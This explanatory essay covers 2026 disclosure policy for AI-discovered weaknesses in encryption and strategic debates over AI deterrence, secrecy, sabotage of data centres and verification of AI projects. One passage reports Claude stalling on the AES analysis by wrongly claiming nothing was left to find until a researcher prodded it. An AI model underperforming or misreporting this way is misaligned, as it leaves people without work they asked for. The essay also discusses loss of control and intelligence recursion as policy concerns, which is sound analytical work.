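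## Weaknesses found by AI in software and encryption

AI models are already finding weaknesses in software and in the mathematics of encryption, though nobody has announced a quantum computer that can break the encryption in wide use. Whoever finds a weakness first can exploit it or warn the people who could repair it. Doing both is hard because a weakness is no use to an attacker once it is repaired.

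### Keeping a flaw or reporting it

Suppose an intelligence agency finds a flaw in a program that its rivals and its own country both use. Exploiting the flaw yields information worth 10 a year, but a rival that also found it would do damage worth 60. If the chance of a rival finding it is 10% a year, the expected damage from staying silent is 6 a year, and the agency does better to keep the flaw secret. If the chance is 25%, the expected damage is 15, and the agency should tell the software's maker. With these invented numbers, the decision switches at about 17%. An AI tool that helps everyone find flaws raises the chance that a rival finds the same one, which makes secrecy less worthwhile even if each flaw is as useful as before.

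The US government reviews such cases through its *Vulnerabilities Equities Process*. An agency that learns of an undisclosed flaw submits it to a board of about ten departments and agencies, including the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the CIA. Under the charter the White House published in 2017, the board asks how many people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely rivals are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a fix. It weighs these factors against the flaw's value for spying, policing or war, taking into account whether the agency could get the same results another way. It also considers how companies and allies would react if they learned that the government had known about the flaw.

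Critics complain that some flaws never reach the board, because the charter exempts those that an agency learned of under a nondisclosure agreement. In 2016 the FBI paid for a tool to unlock an attacker's iPhone but did not buy the technical details, so it had nothing to submit. Outsiders also can't check the board's judgement. The government has said that it disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, but not how many it kept. The NSA, which has much to lose from disclosure, runs the board's secretariat. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) argues that "the scales are tilted" in a process meant to weigh secrecy against safety.

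The process works best when the government holds the secret and the software's maker can fix the flaw. When a company's AI finds the flaw, the company makes the first decision about whom to tell. If the weakness is in the mathematics of a widely used standard, no single maker can repair it.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, but did not release it to the public, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. Anthropic later wrote that the model could, on its own, find and exploit flaws in almost every program its researchers tried. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave selected organisations access to the model so that they could secure their software.

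Anthropic thus revealed that the capability existed and roughly how good it was, but kept it from most people. This gave defenders a head start of about two months. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

Two months is a short time, because finding a flaw is now often quicker than fixing it. In July Anthropic wrote that models were finding so many flaws that the people who check and fix them were struggling to keep up. Until someone fixes a flaw, reporting it lets more people know about it without making anyone safer.

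Rivals could judge Anthropic's progress from the benchmark results in its announcement, and those that thought they could still catch up had reason to try harder. By the end of the year, OpenAI's unreleased models had also found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet. OpenAI would probably have built such models whatever Anthropic announced.

### Two harmless results, published in full

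In July Anthropic published the attacks that Mythos Preview had found on HAWK and on a shortened form of AES. Neither attack threatened any system in use.

HAWK is a candidate in NIST's competition to choose new signature schemes, and it had survived two years of expert review. Mythos Preview found a weakness in it in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher supervising it did not specialize in this kind of cryptography. For a small version of HAWK, the expected work of recovering a key fell from 2<sup>64</sup> steps to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack. Doubling the size of HAWK's keys would restore its strength, but small keys were much of its appeal.

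The AES result matters less because the attack works only if the cipher stops after seven rounds of scrambling, and the version of AES that Anthropic studied uses ten. The attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one, but it requires the target to encrypt about 4 × 10<sup>31</sup> messages of the attacker's choosing, which is far more than is practical.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the weakness in June and gave advance copies of the paper to the US government and to companies. Publishing was then an easy decision because nobody was relying on HAWK, so attackers could not use the paper to steal anything. Exposing such weaknesses before anyone adopts a scheme is also the purpose of NIST's competition.

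The cryptographer Matthew Green thought the HAWK result was much more important than the AES result. He expected it to keep HAWK from becoming a standard, and he found it worrying that the model had produced it without new mathematics, just by using known tools more thoroughly. He regarded the AES result as a modest improvement on work from 2013. Ciphers like AES are messy by design, which leaves an attacker little to exploit. Green was less confident about public-key encryption, which depends on a handful of neat mathematical problems that too few people have studied.

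He also thought checking results had become the bottleneck. Mythos Preview took a week to find the AES attack, and two Anthropic researchers took nearly a month to convince themselves it was correct.

The AES work also shows how news of a success, even without details, can help a rival that uses AI. The first runs ended with messages from Claude that nothing easy was left to find in such a well-studied cipher. Claude made progress only after a researcher wrote that models tend to think the problem is impossible and so don't try. A rival that hears of a successful attack can give its own model the same encouragement, with the better evidence that an attack has already worked.

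Anthropic ended its July account by asking what researchers should do if AI found a weakness in encryption that people were using. By December, AI had found one.

### From private reports to a public warning

Anthropic and OpenAI have said publicly that they found weaknesses in recent months and promptly reported them to the US government. Most of what is known about the months before the public warning comes from unnamed sources. According to VandeHei, private talks had been going on since the summer, and Google was involved to a lesser extent. The companies had not broken encryption, VandeHei writes, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

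The NSA then reportedly asked Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their AI-powered cryptography research. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, cites two people familiar with the matter who said all three had done so. One said Anthropic paused in October, and both said Google's work had effectively stopped in November. VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had complied. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays a *New York Times* report that the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team coordinating with it.

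On November 30 Anthropic published its papers on the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards. The government's warning came two days later, so many people connected it with the papers. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) presented the warning as following those papers, but Anthropic and OpenAI later said that the weaknesses they had reported were unrelated to it.

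On December 2, the NSA told the owners of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. In a joint statement with the White House cyber office and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, NSA officials said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They said the discoveries did not pose an "immediate and widespread threat". *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) notes that the agency did not name the companies or the algorithms. Eight technology companies endorsed the advice the same day.

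On December 3, NIST (2026) said it was confident in its post-quantum standards and urged organisations to adopt them faster. The *Financial Times* reported the same day that OpenAI and Anthropic had made the discoveries, which the two companies confirmed in their joint statement on December 5. Constantin reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told the newspaper that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". His statement doesn't settle whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses, a question that Soghoian also raises, because an agency that knew would have had good reason to hide it.

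Reuters reported the pauses on December 6, along with permanent rules that the NSA was considering. The agency replied on December 8 that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports" (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, 2026), and that it was working with the companies to protect them from foreign spies. This denial does not rule out a pause, because an agency could ask for one in a single field and still think that it was not slowing technology down. The NSA did not say whether it had asked for a pause (DiMolfetta, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, 2026), so its policy on that point was opacity.

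The closest thing to a confirmation came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said on a podcast that the government had "correctly" decided that it should determine who may see such work and when.

| | Stated officially | Reported from unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| **The discoveries** | Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in cryptography now in use | The companies thought they might break encryption with enough computing power |
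| **Talks with the government** | The companies reported promptly and consulted officials on what to disclose and when | The talks had been going on since the summer |
| **Further research** | The companies restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to their models | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused the research at the NSA's request |
| **Future rules** | The NSA is working with the companies against foreign spies | The NSA may require security clearances, limits on what customers' models can do, and a first look at major findings |

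### What the warnings gave away

The government and the companies disclosed some facts and withheld others that would have been useful to both defenders and attackers.

| Fact | Disclosed? | Value to defenders | Value to a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weaknesses exist** | Yes | A reason to act | A reason to search |
| **Post-quantum standards do not share them** | Yes | What to switch to | Where not to look |
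| **The change is urgent** | Yes | A reason to spend money now | A hint that the weaknesses are serious |
| **Which algorithms are weak** | No | Which systems to replace first | Where to look |
| **How the attacks work** | No | Little, since they must replace the encryption anyway | The attacks themselves |
| **When the companies found them** | No | Little | How long the Americans have had them |

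The companies could keep their methods secret fairly easily, but hiding the affected algorithms was harder because useful advice tends to reveal them. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA's guidance told operators to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that websites widely use. Filippo Valsorda, who had earlier checked the origin of the NIST curves, inferred from the flagged algorithms that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer.

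Soghoian collects other hints. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had received a briefing and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him the P-256 curve was broken. Schneier added that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. They may mean only that an attack is faster than it should be, even if nobody could carry it out.

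None of these hints is official, and some may be wrong. But within a week of a warning that named no algorithm, they had given anyone who wanted to find the weakness a plausible place to start.

The statements contained no proof that the weaknesses were real. The companies' plans for their own systems are better evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their move to post-quantum cryptography to take several years, but then said they would finish it in the first half of 2027. A company that had found no weaknesses could also move this quickly, but it would have little reason to accept the expense and disruption.

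### Whether partial disclosure made sense

A software flaw usually stays unfixed until somebody tells the maintainers where it is. In the encryption case, defenders could switch to existing replacements without knowing the method, or even the algorithm. This is the strongest reason to reveal that the weaknesses exist while hiding how they work.

The disclosure hurt American intelligence, since foreign governments can switch too. But much of that loss would have come anyway, because the US government was already pushing everyone to switch. NIST began releasing post-quantum standards in 2024, and Otto reports that an executive order in 2026 moved the deadline for federal agencies from 2035 to 2030. The NSA also warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to read later, and every month of delay would have given them more.

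The chance of rediscovery also favoured an early warning. Two companies had found weaknesses separately, which suggests that a third could. Suppose three foreign groups each have a 20% chance a year of finding the same thing. The probability that none of them finds it is 0.8<sup>1.5</sup> = 0.72 over the six months that Anthropic and OpenAI need to protect their own systems, and 0.8<sup>12</sup> = 0.07 over the four years until the federal deadline. Secrecy can therefore protect organisations that move quickly, but a government probably could not rely on it to protect everyone.

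The disclosure worked less well for its audiences, many of whom heard only one of its two messages, "no immediate threat" and "immediately accelerate". The two are compatible because replacing encryption takes years. Bitcoin, which depends on elliptic-curve signatures, fell sharply in price. Google and the software organisation Mozilla sped up their move to newer encryption, as the government wanted. Soghoian fears that other organisations will rush the change without the years of testing that preceded the year 2000 computer date problem, and bring down important systems.

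One problem was that the most useful technical information came from the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust, partly because it once put a backdoor into a standard. NIST, which sets civilian standards, said much less. According to Soghoian, the experts who know the details have promised secrecy and risk being cut off if they speak.

It was probably right to disclose that the weaknesses existed and withhold the methods. Once the hints were public, there was less reason to keep withholding the names of the affected algorithms. Banks and hospitals can't replace everything at once, and by then an official list of what to replace first would have given them more new information than it gave a rival. If the hints were wrong, though, the list would also have corrected the rival's mistakes.

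### Whether to slow the research

The Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued against slowing the work in a December 2026 article, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*. Goldwasser supports careful disclosure, but thinks no one can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If American researchers stop, others may find the same weaknesses, and defenders will hear about them later. Anthropic and OpenAI cited Goldwasser's argument in their joint statement, adding that cryptographic systems become trusted by surviving repeated attempts to break them.

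Castro (2026) likewise warns in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that limits on finding vulnerabilities could leave American consumers, businesses and the government more exposed. Soghoian told Reuters that foreign AI companies would do the research anyway, because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". The American government tried to control the use and export of strong encryption in the 1990s and eventually failed.

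The best argument for restriction is the risk of theft. Goldwasser's point concerns what a rival can discover alone, but a rival may also steal an American laboratory's discoveries. Restriction would prevent some of those thefts by preventing the discoveries themselves. *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026) quotes the agency's warning that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting" the labs' "models, research, and people". VandeHei points out that the companies are responsible for their own security. Confining the work to a small team would also reduce the number of people who could leak it.

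The proposed clearance requirement would exclude many of the foreign experts whom American companies employ, and one of Reuters' sources said that some cryptographers could lose access to their own work. According to the same report, the pause set Anthropic back nearly two months, and estimates place Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right and the gap is similar in cryptography, the pause used up most of the lead. Giving the NSA a first look at new findings would also let it exploit a weakness before defenders heard of it, which would repeat the conflict of interest that critics see in the Vulnerabilities Equities Process.

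Some invented numbers show what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a rival has a 20% chance of finding a new attack this year by itself, and a 10% chance of stealing it if an American laboratory finds it first. If the two are independent, continuing the research gives the rival a chance of

1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 28%

A pause lowers this to 20%. Whether the difference is worth having depends on what defenders would have learned from the research.

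Users of the older encryption might learn fairly little from another attack on it, because the government has already told them to replace it. The attack would mostly be one more thing for a thief to steal. Banks, governments and software companies are about to spend years installing the new standards, so a weakness found in them now would be much cheaper to fix than one found in 2030. This favours restricting attacks on the old encryption while continuing to test its replacement. It is unclear whether the NSA's reported request made that distinction, although Anthropic published its papers on the new standards in November, after its pause had reportedly begun.

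## Can advanced AI deter, or is it worth more hidden?

Finding weaknesses in encryption is only one use of advanced AI. A government or company that leads in AI as a whole faces a more complicated decision, because its lead has several parts, and rivals can see, copy or counter some much more easily than others.

### The parts of an AI capability

Computing power is the hardest part of an advanced AI programme to hide. Training a leading model takes billions of dollars' worth of chips, and as Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, the data centres that hold them are too large and give off too much heat to be put underground easily. Showing these data centres to a rival gives away little advantage, since the rival still has to get its own chips, but it does reveal where to attack.

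Training methods are the design of a model and the procedures for teaching it. They resemble a code-breaking method, because an employee can memorize one and a rival with enough chips can use it at once. Outsiders can also fail to notice them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it had developed for much less than leading American models cost, partly through better algorithms. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold recalls in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that senior officials from two American administrations said they were surprised, although the United States had been watching Chinese AI for years.

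A model's *weights* are the numbers it learns in training, and a file of them is in effect the finished model. A thief who copies the file avoids paying for the training, and the owner can't switch the copy off. But the thief still needs chips to run it. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a shortage of chips might keep China behind even if it had the same models as the United States.

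Specific uses of advanced AI, such as breaking into a network or picking out targets, are often clandestine capabilities, because a victim that learns of them can repair the flaw or move the target.

| Part | Can the owner hide it? | What a rival could do on learning of it | What the owner can afford to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Computing power** | Hardly | Buy more chips, or attack the data centres | How much it has |
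| **Training methods** | Yes, until a leak or rediscovery | Copy them quickly | The results |
| **Weights** | It can hide the file, if its security is good | Steal the file, or imitate the model | What the model can do |
| **Particular uses** | Usually | Repair the weakness or move the target | Very little |

An owner of advanced AI could therefore show its data centres and test scores while hiding its methods and operations. This might make rivals generally cautious, as Mahnken describes for states known to keep weapons in reserve. But rivals would not learn what the owner could do to them, so showing these things is a weak basis for any specific threat.

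### Deterrence by threatening sabotage

The best-known proposal for AI deterrence relies on the threat of sabotage rather than on fear of AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to deter each other from racing to build *superintelligence*, AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

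They argue that the only state with superintelligence might quickly develop weapons that nobody else could resist, and that if it lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger. A rival therefore has reason to stop the project whichever outcome it expects. It might start by spying, then secretly sabotage a training run, then attack openly through computer networks and, as a last resort, fire missiles at data centres. A state that foresees this should conclude that a bid for dominance isn't worth starting.

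The threat works only if rivals can see the projects and reach them, so the proposal treats secrecy as a danger. It calls on states to explain what kinds of project they would attack, to build data centres far from cities, to accept some inspection, and to avoid fortifying their projects in ways that look like preparation to race ahead.

The best argument for the proposal is that if the threats will exist anyway, each side is safer knowing what would provoke the other. Hendrycks and Khoja write that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on foreign AI projects and prepare attacks on them.

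Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, were among the early critics, and Mazarr restates their main objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would seldom be good enough to justify a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. Each side would watch the other with near paranoia, which could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

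A country can see a rival's chips and data centres, but it may not be able to tell what they are for. In one of Arnold's examples, the United States sees China stockpiling chips and assumes it is racing to build superintelligence, when China is preparing a national cloud computing service. The United States could also miss a new algorithm that matters more than the chips.

Some invented numbers show how hard this makes the decision to attack. Suppose a state watches 50 large foreign projects, one of which is a dash for dominance. Its analysts would recognise a real dash 90% of the time and wrongly raise the alarm about 10% of the others. The chance that any particular alarm is real is

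0.9 / (0.9 + 49 × 0.1) = 16%

For nine in ten alarms to be real, the analysts could wrongly flag only 0.2% of ordinary projects. An error rate that is tolerable when deciding whether to spy more is far too high when deciding whether to launch a missile strike.

**Agreeing on red lines.** The proposal's main red line is an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems do AI research with no people involved. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney expect progress to be too gradual for a red line to work, since a leader could advance in steps that are each too small to fight over. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague limits can deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. That is a fair point about threats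 in general, but a laboratory might hand its research over to AI without outsiders knowing, while everyone would notice a failed power grid.

The two sides also disagree about how much time a rival would have to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence. David Abecassis, another critic they answer, argues that it could take days or weeks, leaving a rival no time.

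Sabotage may not last, because a state can rebuild a data centre or move its training somewhere else. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the supply of advanced chips is fragile enough for a powerful state to block it for months or years. The RAND researchers' deeper objection is that a state that gives up its project loses roughly what it would lose if a rival destroyed it, so it has little reason to stop voluntarily.

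Suppose success would be worth 100 more to a state than stopping, and sabotage would work with probability 0.9. If a sabotaged state loses nothing except its project, racing has an expected gain of 0.1 × 100 = 10, so the threat fails. If sabotage also costs it an extra amount *C*, such as the money it spent on chips, the threat deters only when

0.9 × *C* > 0.1 × 100

or when *C* is above about 11. If sabotage works only half the time, *C* must be above 100. Hendrycks and Khoja don't think the threat has to stop a determined state to be useful. It could still push that state towards less alarming research, or make it spend money on protection that it would otherwise have spent on AI.

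Gartzke and Lindsay's point that cyberattacks make poor threats also applies to sabotaging a data centre. A state can easily prove it has missiles, but firing them at American or Chinese soil could start a nuclear war. The sabotage a state would be most willing to carry out is therefore the hardest to threaten convincingly. A partial exception, which Delaney lists as an option, is claiming to have tampered with a rival's models. Even a false claim could stop a military from trusting its own AI until it had checked the system, though the trick would work less well each time.

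Delaney estimates the probability that the whole argument holds, taking China as the state that feels threatened. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would delay the American program by at least six months, and if that happened, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying the three gives about 25%. These are personal estimates, and raising each to 80% would roughly double the result, to 51%.

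### Locking down the laboratories

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for secrecy in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that American laboratories were protecting their work so badly that they were giving it to China. Rivals can estimate how many chips the United States has and try to match them, but they can't copy methods they don't know about. He estimated that these secret methods could be worth as much as 10 to 100 times more computing power. A model's weights would matter even more once the model could do AI research, because a thief could immediately set thousands of copies to work improving it.

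His strongest argument concerns safety. A country with a secure lead of a year could spend several months of it making a dangerous system safe. If its rival has stolen the same system, any pause lets the rival get ahead. Bostrom gave the same reason for keeping some methods secret near the end of a race.

The drawback is that good security leaves a worried rival unable to see into the project and removes its mildest responses, which are to spy, steal or interfere quietly. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on threatening them with missiles. Delaney accordingly lists forgoing the highest level of cybersecurity as one policy for someone who prefers mutual sabotage to an American race. In a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of the proposal counts stealing model weights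 as sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two states.

That advice is hard to accept in full. Criminals and terrorists can use the same security holes as Chinese intelligence, and they would not be trying to preserve a balance of power. A laboratory could reasonably guard its weights and methods while letting rivals know how much computing power it has and what its models can do in general. Rivals would still worry, but they could partly measure the threat.

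Mazarr would hide computing infrastructure instead. He proposes that the United States disperse, conceal and harden its own so that no attack could destroy it, and that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. This is closer to the logic of nuclear submarines, which countries acknowledge having but keep hidden. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience, along with new defences against AI-enabled weapons. But Mazarr also wants the United States to learn as much as possible about Chinese AI, which would become harder if China concealed its infrastructure too.

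### Why wide use might matter more than secrecy

Both positions assume that a short lead could decide the race. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* rejects the idea of a sprint to a finish line and describes the competition as a "diffusion marathon", which a country wins by spreading AI throughout its economy.

If this is right, secrecy has serious drawbacks. A model that nobody outside the laboratory uses earns nothing and doesn't make a hospital or factory more productive. Customers won't rely on a system without knowing what it does well and where it fails, and independent researchers can't look for faults in a model they can't use. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts tend to see the competition as gradual and applying AI as no less important than having the best model. They also think that freely available models will help China gain influence abroad.

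The argument is weaker for the most dangerous abilities. A country could gain a great deal from widespread use of AI for accounting and medicine without letting everyone use it to break into computers. People can also use a model without having its weights, by sending questions to the company's servers. This would let an owner combine wide use with secrecy, except that a rival can learn from the answers.

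The choice between secrecy and diffusion depends largely on how suddenly AI could become decisive. If a few months' lead would let a country dominate the rest, protecting that lead is worth the lost sales. If advantages build up over years in thousands of businesses, a method that stays secret for only months matters much less than good engineers and cheap electricity. Outsiders can't settle this from past progress alone, because those who expect a sudden change think it will start only when AI takes over its own development.

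### Whether hidden AI could threaten nuclear retaliation

The most serious military worry is that one state could secretly use AI to make another's nuclear weapons useless. *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018) summarises a RAND paper that drew on workshops with nuclear and AI experts. The experts thought AI-controlled doomsday machines unlikely, and worried more that AI might tempt people to take terrible risks, for example if better sensors and analysis made it possible to find submarines and mobile missile launchers. A state might want this ability only for bargaining, but its rival couldn't be sure. The experts also thought better analysis could prevent a misunderstanding from turning into a war.

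Hendrycks and colleagues discuss the threat to submarines and mobile launchers, and Hendrycks and Khoja add the missile defences and cyberweapons that superintelligence might produce. Delaney is more sceptical, because a state can make a disabling cyberattack harder by keeping its nuclear command systems disconnected from outside networks. An attacker might send swarms of tiny drones to block missile launchers, but the drones would probably miss some, possibly leaving the state with dozens of warheads.

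A disarming attack can fail even if it is very likely to disable each launcher. Suppose a country has 200 launchers and an attacker has a 99% chance of disabling each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only a 0.99<sup>200</sup> = 13% chance of disabling them all, and a single survivor might destroy a city. But one flaw in a command network could disable many launchers together. The chances would then not be independent, and the 13% estimate would be much too low. Because AI is good at finding software flaws, the command network is a more immediate concern than the submarines.

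There is little public evidence either way. The RAND paper reports what experts expected, and most later arguments concern systems that did not yet exist. The closest thing to direct evidence is a *New York Times* account, relayed in Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, that the NSA has been using Anthropic's Mythos experimentally to evaluate how well it finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. The account doesn't mention nuclear networks, but if the agency had found a way into one, it would have good reason to hide it.

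Hiding such a success would not reassure China, which can see that American AI is improving quickly and can't rule out a secret breakthrough against its missiles. It might build more warheads or prepare to launch them sooner, even if no breakthrough had happened. A state that neither has nor wants such a capability would gain from convincing its rival of that, but it is hard to prove that a hidden capability doesn't exist.

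### What was shown and hidden in 2026

Companies now hold models stronger than anything the public can use. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (November 2026) reported from more than two dozen sources that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The companies were holding the models back out of caution, but this also denied rivals access. Rivals learned from the leak that public models understate what American laboratories can do, but they did not learn the methods. They also can't collect answers from models they can't query, and outside researchers can't test those models.

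OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability and that it would at first limit the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*. This is selective disclosure, as with Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Both companies were preparing to sell shares, so they also had a commercial reason to appear capable and careful.

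The American government became more secretive about its own tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, used to publish evaluations of leading models. In June 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a report that the administration had ordered CAISI to stop. An executive order that month set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities, under which the NSA director decides when to share results with developers and researchers.

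In a letter objecting to the reported order, Senator Budd's office (2026) noted that CAISI had publicly compared Chinese models with American ones and exposed security flaws in DeepSeek's. Stopping such reports conceals little from China about its own models, but it deprives American businesses of warnings about those flaws. By November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

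This silence helps secrecy, since a centre that never publishes gives no clue about any particular model. But its tests were more credible than a company's claims about its own product, so the government has given up a useful way to convince others of what American AI can and cannot do.

The NSA sees more than the public does. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to "all the models". Defense One notes that he did not name the companies in talks with the agency or say whether any had given it an unreleased system. Under the June order, developers can voluntarily give the government access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The program excludes open-weight models, which anyone can download. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration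 later declined to give a nonprofit group key documents about the program, despite an earlier agreement.

By contrast, the US government was unusually open about copying by Chinese firms. On September 8, the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of industrial-scale *distillation*, which means training a model on another model's answers. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the firms allegedly extracted billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) and sent requests through several providers to avoid detection. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew.

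A US intelligence advisory listed which American models each of six Chinese AI firms had targeted and how each firm had disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Other American companies needed those details to protect themselves, but the accused firms could also read them and learn which disguises had failed. Publishing the details was probably still sensible, because a private warning would have reached fewer companies.

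It is less clear how much distillation gives away. CyberScoop reports that the agencies called it "the core—not merely a supplement" of the firms' strategy. But in an April memo described in the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had written that the copies sell for less than the originals but don't match their full abilities. The two claims are compatible, but they have different implications for a company deciding whether to release a model. If copying is the main source of Chinese progress, withholding the best models would slow that progress considerably. If Chinese firms rely more on their own methods, as DeepSeek says it did for R1, withholding the models would slow them less and still cost American companies sales.

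| Practice | Who learns what | What stays hidden, and from whom |
|---|---|---|
| **Holding back the strongest models** | Everyone learns from leaks that they exist | Their methods and exact abilities, from rivals and independent testers |
| **Ending CAISSI's public reports** | Officials can still see test results | Independent results, from the public and rivals |
| **NSA access before release** | The agency can learn what a new model can do before most others | Which companies take part, from the public and rivals |
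| **The distillation warning** | Everyone learns which firms the agencies accuse, and how they allegedly worked | Little from the accused firms, which can see which disguises failed |

### Checking an AI project without learning how it works

A state might agree to limit its AI projects if it could check that its rival was doing the same, but a human inspector could learn the rival's methods and pass them on. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using an AI inspector that would examine a project on site and report only whether the project followed the agreed rules. They also want states to track advanced chips, which are easier to count than ideas. Later work on such checks includes ways to confirm where chips are, and Hendrycks and Khoja describe this work as early but promising.

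Yonadav Shavit set out a more detailed scheme in 2023. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights in its memory, and the developer would keep records of its training runs. An inspector would later pick chips at random and ask the developer to show that the saved fingerprints came from a declared run that followed the rules. With suitable equipment, a computer that both sides trust could do the checking, so the inspector would never see the weights.

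Random sampling makes a large secret project hard to hide. If an undeclared run uses 5% of the chips and the inspector checks 60, the chance that none of them belongs to the run is 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or about 5%. If the run uses 1%, that chance rises to 55%, and the inspector would have to check about 300 chips to bring it back down to 5%. Sampling can't catch chips that nobody registered, so the scheme also depends on tracking chips from the factory.

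Both sides would have to trust the checking system, and Trail of Bits' forged proof shows how a small mistake in such a program can let a false claim pass. If the inspector is an AI, whoever built it might have trained it to overlook something. Arnold objects that the tools may not be ready until AI has passed the point at which they were needed. Delaney thinks research on them is worth funding whether one prefers mutual sabotage or an American race, because it keeps an agreement possible.

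Even a perfect count of chips would become less useful over time. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given result each year, a limit set today would have to fall to an eighth of its level after three years to prevent the same result. The states would need to agree on each reduction, and the one with the best methods could not explain why a lower limit was necessary without revealing how much its methods had improved.
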